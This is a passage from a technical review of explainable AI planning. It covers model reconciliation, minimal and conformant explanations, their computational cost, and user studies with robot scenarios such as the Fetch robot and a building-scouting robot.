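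4. It chooses a smallest set that meets both requirements: one of the two must be broken, and a broken valve would lower the pressure. Together with the normal pressure, this proves that the pump is broken, and the search stops.

The program does not have to test every set of statements. Each failed attempt reveals a group of statements, at least one of which must appear in any successful explanation. The program always tries a smallest set that includes a statement from every group found so far, so the first set that works has the fewest new statements possible. The explanation that uses the alarm would need three, because the listener does not know that the alarm is silent.

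### Choosing among minimal answers

There is often more than one minimal answer. In the original shopping example, {cooking} and {match} each contain one goal, so neither is smaller. Fouilhé and colleagues suppose that the parent values the match at 3, cooking at 2 and shopping at 1. The parent should then give up cooking, because that leaves goals worth 4, compared with 3 if the match is given up. The system could not work this out from the unsolvable subset alone.

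The smallest correction set can also be the wrong choice. In the version with a visit, the parent can give up either the match or both dinner and the visit. A parent who values the match more than the other two together should give up those two, even though that means losing more goals. To recommend a correction set, the system therefore needs information about how much the goals matter to the user, as well as which of them conflict.

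The number of minimal answers can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so there can be more than a user would want to read, even if each is short. Two unsolvable subsets with no goals in common, one with two goals and the other with three, give six minimal correction sets, because the user can remove any goal from the first and any goal from the second. One task in a user study by Fouilhé and colleagues had 19 goals, 224 minimal unsolvable subsets and 313 minimal correction sets.

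*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) argues for returning more than one plan. Because the user's preferred combination of soft goals is unknown, the planner should return every cost-optimal plan unless another plan achieves the same goals and more. Removing any minimal correction set leaves such a maximal combination of goals, because the user cannot add back any of the removed goals. The paper adds that users may also care about the order in which a plan achieves its goals, such as whom they visit first. The planner may therefore need to return plans that achieve the same goals in different orders.

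Fouilhé and colleagues discuss selecting a few explanations or summarising them. They note that researchers often select by size, but could instead ask users to rank their goals. In their own system, a language model puts the explanations into words and can select or summarise them, following a strategy that designers illustrate with examples in its instructions. This may produce a manageable answer, but the formal definitions do not determine which strategy is right.

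Khan and colleagues' method can rank reasons because the designer has already given each outcome a reward. University advisers who were shown the explanations objected that the system considered only degree requirements, whereas advisers also consider a student's interests and career plans. Some students still disagreed with a recommendation after reading the explanation, mostly because of something the system had not modelled. Khan and colleagues concluded that no explanation could have changed those students' minds.

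## Explaining when the listener's knowledge is uncertain

An explanation that is minimal for one listener can fail for another. The arm rule (moving requires a tucked arm) explains the Fetch robot's plan to a listener who knows none of the three model differences. It fails for a listener who knows that the robot must crouch but not that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

A system that is uncertain what the listener knows can look for an explanation that works for every state of knowledge the listener might have, or it can use the listener's question as evidence of what they don't know. These approaches change what counts as a "minimal" explanation.

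### Planning for every possible listener

Sreedharan and colleagues represent this uncertainty with an annotated model. It contains the statements that the system is sure are in the listener's model and, separately, the preconditions, effects, starting facts and goals that may or may not be there, each with a probability. With *k* uncertain statements, there are 2ᵏ candidate models. To find the likelihood L(*M*) of a candidate *M*, the system multiplies together the probability *p* of each uncertain statement that *M* contains and 1 − *p* for each one that it lacks. The robustness of an explanation *E* is then

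R(*E*) = the sum of L(*M*) over every candidate *M* in which the plan is optimal after the corrections *E*.

An explanation with a robustness of 1 works for every candidate, and Sreedharan and colleagues call it conformant.

Suppose the system assigns probability 0 to the Fetch listener knowing the arm rule, 0.3 to the listener knowing the torso rule (moving requires a crouched torso), and 0.2 to the listener knowing the tuck effect (tucking the arm also crouches the torso). The listener may know both of the last two, only one of them, or neither, so there are four candidates for what the listener knows.

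| What the listener already knows | Likelihood | Smallest explanation | Plan after the arm rule alone | Plan after the arm rule and the tuck effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Arm rule | Optimal | Optimal |
| Torso rule only | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Tuck effect | Fails | Optimal |
| Tuck effect only | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Arm rule or torso rule | Optimal | Optimal |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | None needed | Optimal | Optimal |

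The arm rule alone has a robustness of 0.56 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.76, more than any other single correction. Combining the tuck effect with either the arm rule or the torso rule gives a robustness of 1. No individual listener in the table needs more than one correction, but a conformant explanation needs two because the explainer doesn't know which listener is present.

These two pairs are also the minimally monotonic explanations (MMEs) from the original Fetch example. An MME remains valid if the listener later learns other true facts, while a conformant explanation remains valid whichever true facts the listener already knows. Here, both requirements lead to the same test.

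Multiplying the probabilities to get the likelihoods assumes that the two pieces of knowledge are independent. That may be wrong, since someone who has read the manual probably knows both. If every listener knows either both or neither, the second and third rows of the table can be removed and the arm rule alone is conformant. Overestimating the variety of possible listeners can thus make an explanation longer than necessary.

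The program needs only two tests for each set of corrections, even when 20 uncertain statements produce more than a million candidates. It builds one model in which the uncertain statements make the task as easy as possible and one in which they make it as hard as possible. If no plan beats the robot's in the easiest model, none does in any candidate, because a plan that works in a harder model also works in the easiest one. If the robot's plan works in the hardest model, it works in every candidate. In the Fetch example, the hardest model has the torso rule without the tuck effect, and the arm rule alone fails there.

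In a larger example, the robot that scouts a damaged building is unsure about four items in the commander's model, so there are 16 candidate models. The conformant explanation contains three corrections, but the commander already knows one of them, that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such unnecessary information can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

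The same method can produce one explanation for several people. The program treats a statement as certain if everyone believes it and as uncertain if only some do. In another version of the building example, the commander is wrong about two corridors, and a colleague inside the building is wrong about those two and one more. A joint explanation corrects all three, so the commander hears one thing they already know. With separate explanations, the commander's would be shorter, but Sreedharan and colleagues worry that teammates who hear different accounts may become confused, since teams rely on a shared understanding of the task.

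### Asking before explaining

A system can avoid unnecessary corrections by asking what the listener knows. Sreedharan and colleagues use the term conditional (or contingent) explanation for a plan for a conversation in which the next question or correction depends on the listener's previous answer.

The Fetch system could ask whether the robot has to crouch before it moves. If the listener says no, the system only has to explain the arm rule, whether or not they know the tuck effect; if they say yes, it only has to explain the tuck effect. The question reduces the explanation from two corrections to one. Sreedharan and colleagues count a question the same as a correction, so by their measure one question and one correction are no shorter than the two corrections in the conformant explanation. The exchange is better only if answering a question takes less effort than absorbing a correction.

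The choice of whether to ask also depends on how the program values the possible answers. Suppose the conformant explanation has three corrections, and that one answer to a question would make all of them unnecessary while the other would leave all three to give. An ordinary search adds the costs of both branches to the cost of the question, gets 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, and decides not to ask. Sreedharan and colleagues instead value the two branches at

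min(*h*₁, *h*₂) + γ × max(*h*₁, *h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are their costs and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, asking costs 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than 3, so the program asks. The formula ignores how likely each answer is, even though the annotated model contains that information. If the aim were to keep the average exchange short, asking would be worthwhile in this example whenever the helpful answer had a probability above one third.

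A question can also reveal the fact it asks about. In the building example, the robot asks, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" The commander says yes, and the robot has nothing left to explain. A commander who did not know about the collapse would have learned of it from the question. Asking "Which paths do you think are open?" would avoid this but would take longer to answer.

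If a system finds out what someone does not know so that it can say less, the charge of lying by omission is harder to dismiss. In the Fetch example, a listener who says that the robot need not crouch reveals a false belief, which the shortest explanation leaves uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge the ethical question but point out that people also select from the available reasons when they explain something. They also describe a faster method that guesses what the listener believes, finds an explanation that would work if the guesses were right, and then asks the listener to confirm them. This method does not guarantee the shortest explanation.

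### Restoring only the missing detail

The alternative a listener proposes is evidence of what they know. In *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) assume that the listener has a simplified version of the planner's model. They simplify a model by deleting certain facts from the starting state, the goal and the actions. Every plan that works in the full model also works in the simplified one, but so do some plans that fail in the full model.

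In one example, a rover on Mars has to sample a rock. Sampling requires a battery level above 75 per cent, so the rover first goes back to its lander to recharge. An observer asks why it does not drive straight to the rock. Anyone who expects this to work must be unaware of the battery requirement. An engineer might instead suggest charging from the solar cells on the way. The engineer evidently knows about the rover's energy needs but not that its solar panels are inactive. The observer therefore needs to be told about the battery requirement, and the engineer about the inactive panels.

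The program looks for the smallest set of deleted facts it can restore to refute the listener's foils. It needs to check only the most simplified models in which the foils succeed. Restoring a fact can make a foil fail by adding a requirement the foil does not meet, but it never makes a failed foil work. Any set of restored facts that refutes the foils in the most simplified models therefore also refutes them in every more detailed one.

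Unlike a conformant explanation, this one includes no superfluous facts. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a lowest-cost explanation for the simplest candidates is also a lowest-cost explanation for the actual listener, even though the system never identifies the listener's model. The listener's foil works in the listener's model, so the listener must lack every fact that would make it fail. The system can therefore restore any of those facts without repeating something the listener knows. The proof assumes that the listener's model differs from the planner's only by omitting facts.

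Explaining why a single foil fails always takes just one restored fact, because one unmet requirement is enough to make a plan fail. Several foils may need several facts. Each fact refutes some of the foils, so choosing the fewest facts that together refute them all is a set-cover problem. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

One fact can still take many statements to explain. The rover's explanation covers every use of the battery fact, including that sampling soil requires the same charge, although the observer asked only about a rock. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore measure an explanation's size by the number of changes it makes to the listener's model. Designers can also put easier facts first. A household robot putting away groceries can try to explain itself with the rule that medicines go in the medicine cabinet before it mentions how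 its hand can grip a bottle. The preferred explanation is then the one the designer ranks easiest, which may not have the fewest facts.

The method also works for listeners with false beliefs, as long as their model uses only facts that the planner's model also uses. The system gives a complete account of each fact it selects, which corrects any mistakes about that fact, and the refutation holds even if the listener is wrong about other facts. But the listener may already know much of this account. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations could be much larger than those of ordinary model reconciliation, where the system has the listener's model and can correct a single statement.

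Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether less detail makes a task easier. Twenty-eight students played a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing a box to a target. The game did not state what each action required, but when a player tried an invalid move, it explained why the move was invalid. Half the players saw the full state and model, and the other half saw a simplified version built around one failed requirement. The second group finished in an average of 164 seconds, compared with 201 for the first, and reported a lower workload (8.4 versus 10.1 on a standard weighted scale). These results favour leaving out detail, but the groups were small and they report no statistical test. The program also picked the failed requirement at random instead of searching for the best simplification, so the experiment did not test minimal explanations.

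### Raising the probability of a conclusion

An explanation can also succeed to a degree. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give each statement in the listener's knowledge base a weight. The probability of a possible state of affairs is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the statements that are true in it. An explanation of a conclusion φ then has two parts, a set ε⁺ of the planner's statements and a set ε⁻ of the listener's beliefs that the planner considers false. They must satisfy

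P(φ | ε⁺) > P(φ) and P(ε⁺ | not ε⁻) > P(ε⁺).

The planner's statements must make the conclusion more probable to the listener, and giving up the false beliefs must make those statements more probable.

Their worked example uses letters, which can be read as statements about a lorry's route. The planner knows that today is a weekday, that the bridge is closed, and that a closed bridge means the lorry must take a detour. The listener believes, with a weight of 2 each, that today is a weekday and that the bridge does not close on weekdays. The listener initially gives the detour a probability of 50 per cent.

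- "The bridge is closed" leaves the probability at 50 per cent, because the listener does not know what follows from it.
- "If the bridge is closed, the lorry must take a detour" raises it to 55 per cent.
- Both statements together raise it to 100 per cent.

The rule alone therefore qualifies as an explanation, although it barely changes the listener's mind. The two statements together are conclusive if the listener accepts them, but they conflict with the listener's belief that the bridge does not close on weekdays, and the listener gives them a joint probability of just under 10 per cent. If the listener gives up that belief, the joint probability rises to 50 per cent.

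The definition does not require an explanation to be minimal. Vasileiou and colleagues rank explanations mainly by explanatory gain, the sum of the base 2 logarithms of the two increases in probability, and add a smaller amount for how probable the statements were to begin with. Adding an irrelevant statement can therefore raise an explanation's score. Suppose the system adds "today is a weekday" to the two statements about the bridge. The listener already thinks this is probably true, and the conclusion does not depend on it. But three statements are less likely to be true together than two, so their initial probability is only about 5 per cent. Giving up the false belief still raises it to 50 per cent. This increase is twice as large as it was for the two statements alone, so the longer explanation scores higher.

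To keep explanations short, their program first finds the most probable states of affairs in which the conclusion is true. It then keeps only the planner's statements that hold in all of them and looks for a smallest explanation among these. A shorter explanation may exist among the statements it has discarded.

The probabilities can also mean two different things. Vasileiou and colleagues use them for the system's uncertainty about the listener, but also justify them by arguing that people hold beliefs with varying confidence. A probability of 0.5 for "the bridge is open" could mean that half of all drivers are certain it is open, or that one driver is only half sure. In the first case, the system should find out which kind of driver it is talking to. In the second, there is nothing to find out, but evidence would help. The method also assumes that the system has the weighted beliefs from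 the start. Vasileiou and colleagues leave learning them to future work, and tested their programs with random weights instead of people's beliefs.

### Finding a reason in the listener's vocabulary

The methods so far require a planning model written in terms a person can understand. An agent that learned its task with a neural network may have no such model. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues explain such an agent's decisions with concepts that the user supplies (*Bridging the Gap*, 2020). For each concept, they train a classifier, a program that determines whether the concept applies in a given state. The system must also be able to try out actions in the agent's internal model or a simulator.

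They use a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to reach a key. Its plan is to climb down, jump over a skull and go to the key, at a cost of 20. A user might ask why it does not simply walk left, through the skull. The simulator shows that this fails but not why. The system finds a reason as follows:

1. It lists every concept that is absent in the state where the action failed, such as "the skull is not on the left".
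2. It samples other states near those in the plan and the foil, and tries the same action there.
3. Whenever the action succeeds in a state where a listed concept is absent, it removes that concept from the list, because the action evidently does not require it.
4. When it has used up its allotted number of samples, it gives any concept still on the list as the missing precondition.

If the list becomes empty, the system reports that the user's concepts cannot explain the failure. This result is useful because it shows that the user and the system lack a common vocabulary. If several concepts remain, the system picks one. Sreedharan and colleagues justify giving a single precondition by citing research on how people select explanations. But a concept may remain on the list only because it happened to be present in every sampled state where the action succeeded. The system therefore calculates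 its confidence in each explanation and gives only those whose confidence is above a set threshold.

The user might also suggest attacking the skull, which works but costs more. The system then looks for the fewest concepts that show the suggestion must cost more than the agent's plan. One is enough here, because attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500, more than the agent's whole plan. The system does not have to describe what else affects cost.

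"Minimal" here means minimal in the user's vocabulary, and a different set of concepts could make the explanation longer or shorter. The method accounts for which concepts the listener has but not which facts they know, so a player who already knows that touching the skull is fatal would still receive that explanation.

### Letting a language model infer the gap

In 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center described a system that needs no formal model of the listener. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* concerns a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. The user might ask why the robot cannot grasp "the greenish cup". A language model identifies the action and the object in the question and compares them with the robot's own records in four steps:

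1. Is the object in the database of things the robot knows? If not, that is the explanation.
2. Can the robot perform the action now? If so, it tells the user that nothing is preventing it.
3. Has the robot detected the object in its surroundings? If not, it says so.
4. Is the action waiting for an unmet precondition? If so, the robot names it. Otherwise it says that it has not been trained to perform the action.

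The user can accept the explanation or dispute it. If the robot says it cannot put something in the microwave because the door is closed, the user can reply that the door is open, and the system corrects the robot's record. Ordinary model reconciliation corrects only the listener's model, so it is poorly suited to a robot whose camera may have missed an object in plain view.

The researchers tried the system on the real robot, asking the questions themselves, and report that it answered all of them correctly. They also tested it on 40 simulated episodes, running each three times. One researcher and a language model each rated the answers. The system was right about undetected objects every time and about unmet preconditions 79 per cent of the time. Its suggestions for solving a detection problem, such as moving the wheelchair for a better view, were right 78 per cent of the time. A language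 model that saw the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks.

Many of the errors about preconditions came from obscure names in the robot's records. The kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Accuracy rose to 92 per cent with a dictionary of such terms. The researchers used a fairly small language model on a local workstation, so a larger one might do better. The model that produced the answers also rated them, although its ratings agreed closely with the researcher's. The simulated tests of explanations covered only two of the five types of answer, and no users took part. The researchers say a user study would be needed to learn whether people find the explanations helpful.

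Each answer addresses only one gap because the system gives the first reason that the four steps find, which may not be sufficient. If the robot has not detected a mug and also needs to open a cabinet before it can put the mug away, the user hears only about the mug and discovers the second problem later. Without an explicit listener's model, the system cannot test whether an explanation settles the question, so it cannot show that the explanation is complete or that a shorter one would fail. It relies on the user to object or ask again, which may be acceptable for a robot that performs one action at a time under the user's control. The researchers leave to future work the problem of explaining why a longer plan is optimal. With such a plan, a listener who accepts an inadequate explanation may not notice the problem until several actions later.

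## Measured length and computing cost of minimal explanations

A system can guarantee the shortest sufficient explanation only by ruling out every shorter one. This takes computing time, and how much shorter the explanations become varies widely between kinds of task.

### Explanation length in the 2017 tests

Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation on four problems in each of three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld, where a robot arm restacks blocks; Rover, where vehicles collect samples and transmit the results; and Logistics, where lorries and aeroplanes deliver parcels. They made the listener's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's model. They computed the plan patch explanation, the minimally complete explanation (MCE) and the minimally monotonic explanation (MME), which must also remain valid whatever true facts the listener learns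 later.

| | BlocksWorld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model differences | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Corrections in plan patch | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Corrections in MME | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Corrections in MCE | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Seconds to find MME | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |
| Seconds to find MCE | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |

A designer can't assume that a minimal explanation will be short. In Rover, one or two corrections were enough instead of ten. In Logistics, the plan depended on almost everything the researchers had deleted, so minimizing the explanation removed one correction in two of the problems and none in the other two.

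Chakraborti and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the MCE is shorter than the MME, which is much shorter than the full list. Their results fit this only in BlocksWorld. In all eight Rover and Logistics problems the MCE and the MME were the same length, so protecting the explanation against later learning gave the listener nothing extra to take in. That protection could still require a lot of computing time, as the Rover times show.

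### Why the search takes so long

Each step of the search tests whether the plan is optimal in a different model, which requires solving a planning problem. If the MCE has three of ten possible corrections, the search must first rule out all 56 smaller sets (one empty, ten single corrections and 45 pairs) and then try up to 120 sets of three. Without shortcuts, it could solve up to 176 planning problems to produce one short explanation.

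The search for an MME takes longer when the MME is shorter. If the MME contains *k* of ten corrections, the listener can safely keep the other 10 − *k* mistakes, and the search has to work through every combination of those, which is at least 2¹⁰⁻ᵏ models. In BlocksWorld, the search took 1,101 seconds for an MME of three corrections, 586 for one of four, and 305 and 309 for two MMEs of five. The time roughly doubled with each correction fewer, closely matching the growth in the number of models.

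In a second experiment, the researchers made new listener models for four BlocksWorld problems and increased the number of differences. Finding the MCE took between 2.2 and 18.5 seconds with three differences, and between 48 and 6,850 seconds (nearly two hours) with ten. In the first experiment, which also had ten differences in BlocksWorld, the same search method never took more than 127 seconds, so the time depends heavily on which parts of the model the listener is missing.

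The approximate search, which replaces the optimality test with quicker checks, saved little time in BlocksWorld and Rover. In two Logistics problems it cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but its explanations were incomplete. It returned three corrections, while the exact search returned the minimum of five. A listener given only those three would still think another plan was better than the planner's.

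These times come from one program on a 12-core server in 2017, so they are a poor guide to current speeds. They also cover only classical planning. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, published in 2026, notes that the methods for known and for uncertain listener models both consider only optimal solutions to classical problems.

### How hard the problem is in theory

*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) proves that much of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, rather than in badly designed programs. It examines how hard it is to decide whether an explanation with exactly *k* corrections exists when every action has a cost of one. The answer uses three classes of problem, in whose definitions "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

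- NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems of the form "is there an *X* such that, for every *Y*, a certain condition holds?", where a program can check the condition quickly for any given *X* and *Y*.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a limited amount of memory (again a fixed power of the input size), however long it takes.

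A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Deciding whether an explanation of size *k* exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem has this form because we must determine whether there are *k* corrections under which the plan works and every shorter sequence of actions fails. In the Fetch example, the arm rule is such a correction for *k* = 1, because the robot's four actions then reach the goal and no three actions do.

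Requiring a short explanation makes the problem hard. The system can list all the differences between the models in time proportional to their length. Requiring an optimal plan also adds difficulty. Sreedharan and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Songtuan Lin and Pascal Bercher that finding the fewest changes that make a given plan work, whether or not it is optimal, is only NP-complete in most cases.

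Classical planning with no limit on plan length is PSPACE-complete, so finding a minimal explanation is easier than planning in general, assuming that several complexity classes are distinct, as most researchers believe. Sreedharan and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because the explainer already has a plan and only needs to consider shorter ones. Finding a plan within such a length limit is NP-complete, and finding a minimal explanation is harder than that under the same assumption.

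Results of this kind describe the worst case, so programs could still be fast on ordinary problems. The proof suggests a possible approach because it turns the question into a logical formula, which existing solvers could test for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on until they found an explanation. The researchers did not establish whether this would outperform the 2017 search.

### Faster searches and approximations

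Vasileiou and colleagues compared the 2017 program with their own search, which uses hitting sets to avoid testing most sets of statements. They ran both on a laptop, with a limit of 1,500 seconds, using four problems from each of the same three domains. The table shows the range of times in seconds for different kinds of damage to the actions in the listener's model.

| Removed from every action | 2017 search | Hitting-set search |
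|---|---|---|
| One precondition | 0.4–18 | 0.05–4 |
| One effect | 0.2–3 | 0.05–1 |
| One of each | 1–141 | 0.1–125 |
| Several of each | Over the limit every time | 0.2–137 |
| All preconditions | 130–356 | 0.2–145 |

The newer search had the largest speed advantage when the listener's model was missing a lot. On one Logistics problem with all preconditions removed, it took 0.2 seconds and the older program took 271 seconds. But the newer search was sometimes slower. On one BlocksWorld problem with one precondition and one effect missing from each action, it took 125 seconds and the older program took 9.5 seconds.

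Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati object that the two programs solve somewhat different problems. (Sreedharan and Kambhampati also worked on the older one.) The hitting-set program first adds whatever the listener needs in order to see that the plan works, then searches for the smallest proof that it is optimal. The first choice can make the second explanation longer than necessary, so the total may not be minimal. The program can also fail to remove a false belief that does not contradict anything in the planner's model, such as the belief that an action has an extra useful effect. Vasileiou and colleagues could not have detected this second weakness in their tests, because they only deleted statements from the listener's actions. The hitting-set program is faster, but part of its advantage may come from solving an easier task.

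Accepting a nearly minimal explanation also saves time. Sreedharan and colleagues use a greedy method for the NP-hard problem of finding the lowest-cost set of missing facts that refutes several foils. The method repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per remaining foil refuted. They state that the resulting set's cost is at most ln *k* times the minimum, where *k* is the largest number of foils that a single fact refutes. This bound can't be right for small *k*, since ln 2 is below 1 and no set can have a cost below the minimum. The standard bound for this method is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* times the minimum, or about 2.1 times when *k* is four.

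In practice, the greedy method came much closer to the minimum than that. The researchers tested it on 30 problems in each of five domains. With four foils, the average cost of its explanations was between 1 and 7 per cent above the minimum, and it took between 40 and 76 per cent less time than an exhaustive search. With a single foil, it offered no advantage and was slower in three of the five domains.

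Model restriction does not search for a minimum. In tests using ten random questions of each type for 12 problems, adding the user's demand to the task delayed the planner's first plan by a median of less than four seconds in every problem. At the extremes, in one hard problem about stacking crates at depots, forbidding an action added 117 seconds and replacing an action saved 245. These times cover only finding a first plan, however poor, and not proving that the user's alternative is worse.

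### The price of an uncertain listener

When the system is unsure what the listener knows, it can give a conformant explanation, which works for every possible listener, or a conditional one, which asks questions first. Sreedharan and colleagues compared the two on ten problems in each of the three domains from the 2017 tests. For each problem, they created the listener's model by removing five random items from the planner's model, and they made the system uncertain about three items.

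The conformant explanations averaged 3.7 corrections over the 30 problems. The conditional ones averaged 3.0, but the system also asked an average of 1.6 questions. Asking shortened the explanation in 17 problems and never lengthened it. But if a question counts as much as a correction, the exchange was longer in 19 problems and shorter in only four. Two of those four are odd, because the system asked nothing and still gave fewer corrections than the conformant explanation, which is supposed to be minimal. The conditional search was also slower in 28 of the 30 problems. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how much less effort a question takes than a correction, which these tests did not measure.

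The slowest searches of both kinds took almost half an hour. The method that guesses first and then checks the guess found its first explanation within 30 seconds every time.

When the listener's model is uncertain, one conformant search across all the candidate models can be faster than finding a separate MCE for each. With 16 candidates, the conformant search took 292 seconds, while the separate searches took 936. With two candidates, the times were almost equal.

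### Simulated listeners and the counting of corrections

The tests created all these simulated listeners by randomly altering a correct model. Real misunderstandings tend to come in groups, and people also hold false beliefs, but the tests of MCEs and hitting sets only removed true statements. In the tests of conditional explanations, the program checked each question against the simulated listener's model, so the answers were always correct, whereas a person may misunderstand the question or not know what they believe.

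The proportion saved also depends on how many statements the researchers chose to delete from the listener's model. Suppose that model differs from the planner's in ten places, and the listener needs only two corrections. If the researchers delete another 90 statements that are irrelevant to the plan, the explanation drops from 20 per cent of the full list of differences to 2 per cent, although the listener still hears the same two corrections. The number of corrections is therefore more informative than the percentage.

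The measured length of an explanation also depends on what counts as one item. In the tests with simplified models, explaining the one fact that refuted a single foil took, on average, fewer than four changes to the listener's model in Rover but about 51 in Sokoban. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation's difficulty may also depend on the listener's mental load and familiarity with the concepts, and say they count changes to keep the discussion simple. For example, two corrections about unfamiliar machinery could easily be harder to follow than five about blocked corridors.

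## Experiments on whether people give and prefer short explanations

Researchers who have tested explanations on people instead of simulated listeners have studied whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the task, and whether they then judge the decision correctly. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a driver may enjoy a detailed account of a route but be unable to plan a similar one, and a persuasive account may convince the driver that a bad route is good. Researchers have also asked people to give their own explanations, to see what they include.

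### Explaining a plan to a teammate

Sreedharan and colleagues ran two experiments using the scenario in which a robot scouts a damaged building for a commander outside. They chose this setting because people without training can follow a route on a map. The robot's map and the commander's differed only in where rubble blocked the way, so none of the corrections were about what an action requires or does. Chakraborti and colleagues described the same experiments earlier, in 2018.

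In the first experiment, students played the robot. Each saw the real map, with the robot's plan marked on it, beside a teammate's faulty map. The student marked changes on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan would work and that no better one existed. Each student did this for 12 plans. The researchers discarded the answers of five students who had misread the instructions, which left 22 students. Twelve of them could mark as many changes as they liked, and the other ten were also told to use the least information they felt was needed.

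The researchers compared each set of marks with the explanations their programs would give for the same plan. Students who were free to choose mostly gave every difference between the maps. Those told to use the least information mostly gave minimally complete explanations (MCEs). Few in either group gave plan patch explanations, which cover only the differences that concern actions in the plan.

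Sreedharan and colleagues predicted that people would leave out details irrelevant to the plan, and that their explanations would be closer to MCEs than to full lists even when nobody told them to be brief. They report that neither prediction was supported. They suggest the students included every detail because the full lists were fairly short and nobody was in a hurry.

Another possible reason is that a full list is easier to produce. To find the smallest sufficient set, a student has to imagine the teammate's map after various combinations of corrections and look for a better route on each. Copying every difference takes no such reasoning and always works. If the students chose full lists to save effort, their choice is weak evidence of what they thought a teammate would want to read.

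The researchers conclude from the second group that people prefer to give MCEs when communication is restricted. However, they only asked people to be brief, which most were, and did not restrict communication by, for instance, allowing only three marks per map. The result shows that untrained students can usually find a minimal explanation on a small map, but not that they would choose to give one.

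The experiment also cannot establish that people naturally explain plans by correcting the listener's model, because the researchers acknowledge that they primed everyone by first showing them how to annotate a map. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* cites the two experiments as showing that people understood such explanations and believed they were necessary. In a questionnaire, most participants did agree that map updates were necessary to explain their plans, but fewer thought they were sufficient. The group told to be brief was less confident than the other, perhaps because of that instruction.

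Many students in the free group added written comments. Some worked out how much the plan cost compared with an alternative, which makes an explanation longer than an MCE but does a comparison that a list of corrections leaves to the listener. Others explained why the plan was better than particular alternatives. The researchers also noticed that some explanations made sense only for a plan the robot had already carried out. If the commander has watched the robot come through a corridor marked as blocked, nobody needs to say that the corridor was clear, so relying on what the listener has seen can make an explanation shorter than an MCE.

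One group had 12 students and the other had 10, all recruited through a university department, so a few people with unusual habits could have changed the totals considerably. The researchers report no significance test.

### Judging the robot's plan

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander in a game. Each player saw a map that might be out of date, asked the robot for a plan, and had to decide whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. The player could first ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to the map. Players gained 50 points for a correct verdict, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could skip to the next map without losing points. The researchers also warned players that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible. Each player received $10, and the top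 scorers received another $10.

When a player asked about a plan that was optimal for the robot, the program randomly gave an MCE, a full-difference explanation or a plan patch explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues report that the players who asked overwhelmingly reached the right verdict, whichever type they received. After an MCE or a full-difference explanation, the right verdict was that the plan was optimal.

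On some maps (the researchers say four in one place and five in another), the plan patch explanation left a better-looking alternative in place. Players there generally concluded that the robot's plan was workable but not optimal. This followed from what they had been told, and the researchers counted it as correct, but the plan was in fact the best available. A short, incomplete explanation can therefore mislead an attentive listener.

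This experiment is the most direct evidence that an MCE can be sufficient, since players who received one usually reached the right verdict without hearing about the other differences. It does not show that an MCE is better than a full explanation, because the researchers did not test whether accuracy differed between the two. They also do not report how long players spent on each explanation or how hard they found it. This is an important omission because the main practical argument for brevity is that it saves the listener time and effort.

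The study's design also partly explains the high success rate. After an MCE or a full-difference explanation, a player who trusted the robot and always answered "optimal" would have been right every time. Players' answers after incomplete plan patches are better evidence that they were reasoning about the map. The researchers counted only players who had asked for an explanation, because the others might have been working from a different idea of the map. So there is no comparison group that judged the same plans without an explanation, and the players who asked for one may have been more careful than the rest.

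Most players agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. They answered these questions once, at the end of the game, when they could have seen several types of explanation, so we can't tell from their answers which type they liked best.

### When people ask for an explanation

In model reconciliation, a listener needs an explanation when the plan is not optimal in the listener's model, but the players often behaved differently. About 40 per cent of the time, they did not ask for an explanation although their map showed a better route. When the robot's plan was already the best on their map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

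Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the unexpected requests to the fear of a large penalty and the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. They think the missing requests were most likely due to limits on what people can work out, and partly to a weakness in the theory. A player who overlooks the better route has no reason to be puzzled by the robot's plan. Other players may have seen the better route, trusted their own map and marked the robot's plan as suboptimal without asking. They found no sign that people asked less as they came to trust the robot.

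The 5-point deduction for an explanation is unlikely to be the main reason for the missing requests. A player who asked for one on all 12 maps and always judged correctly would have scored 12 × (50 − 5) = 540 points, exactly enough for the highest bonus.

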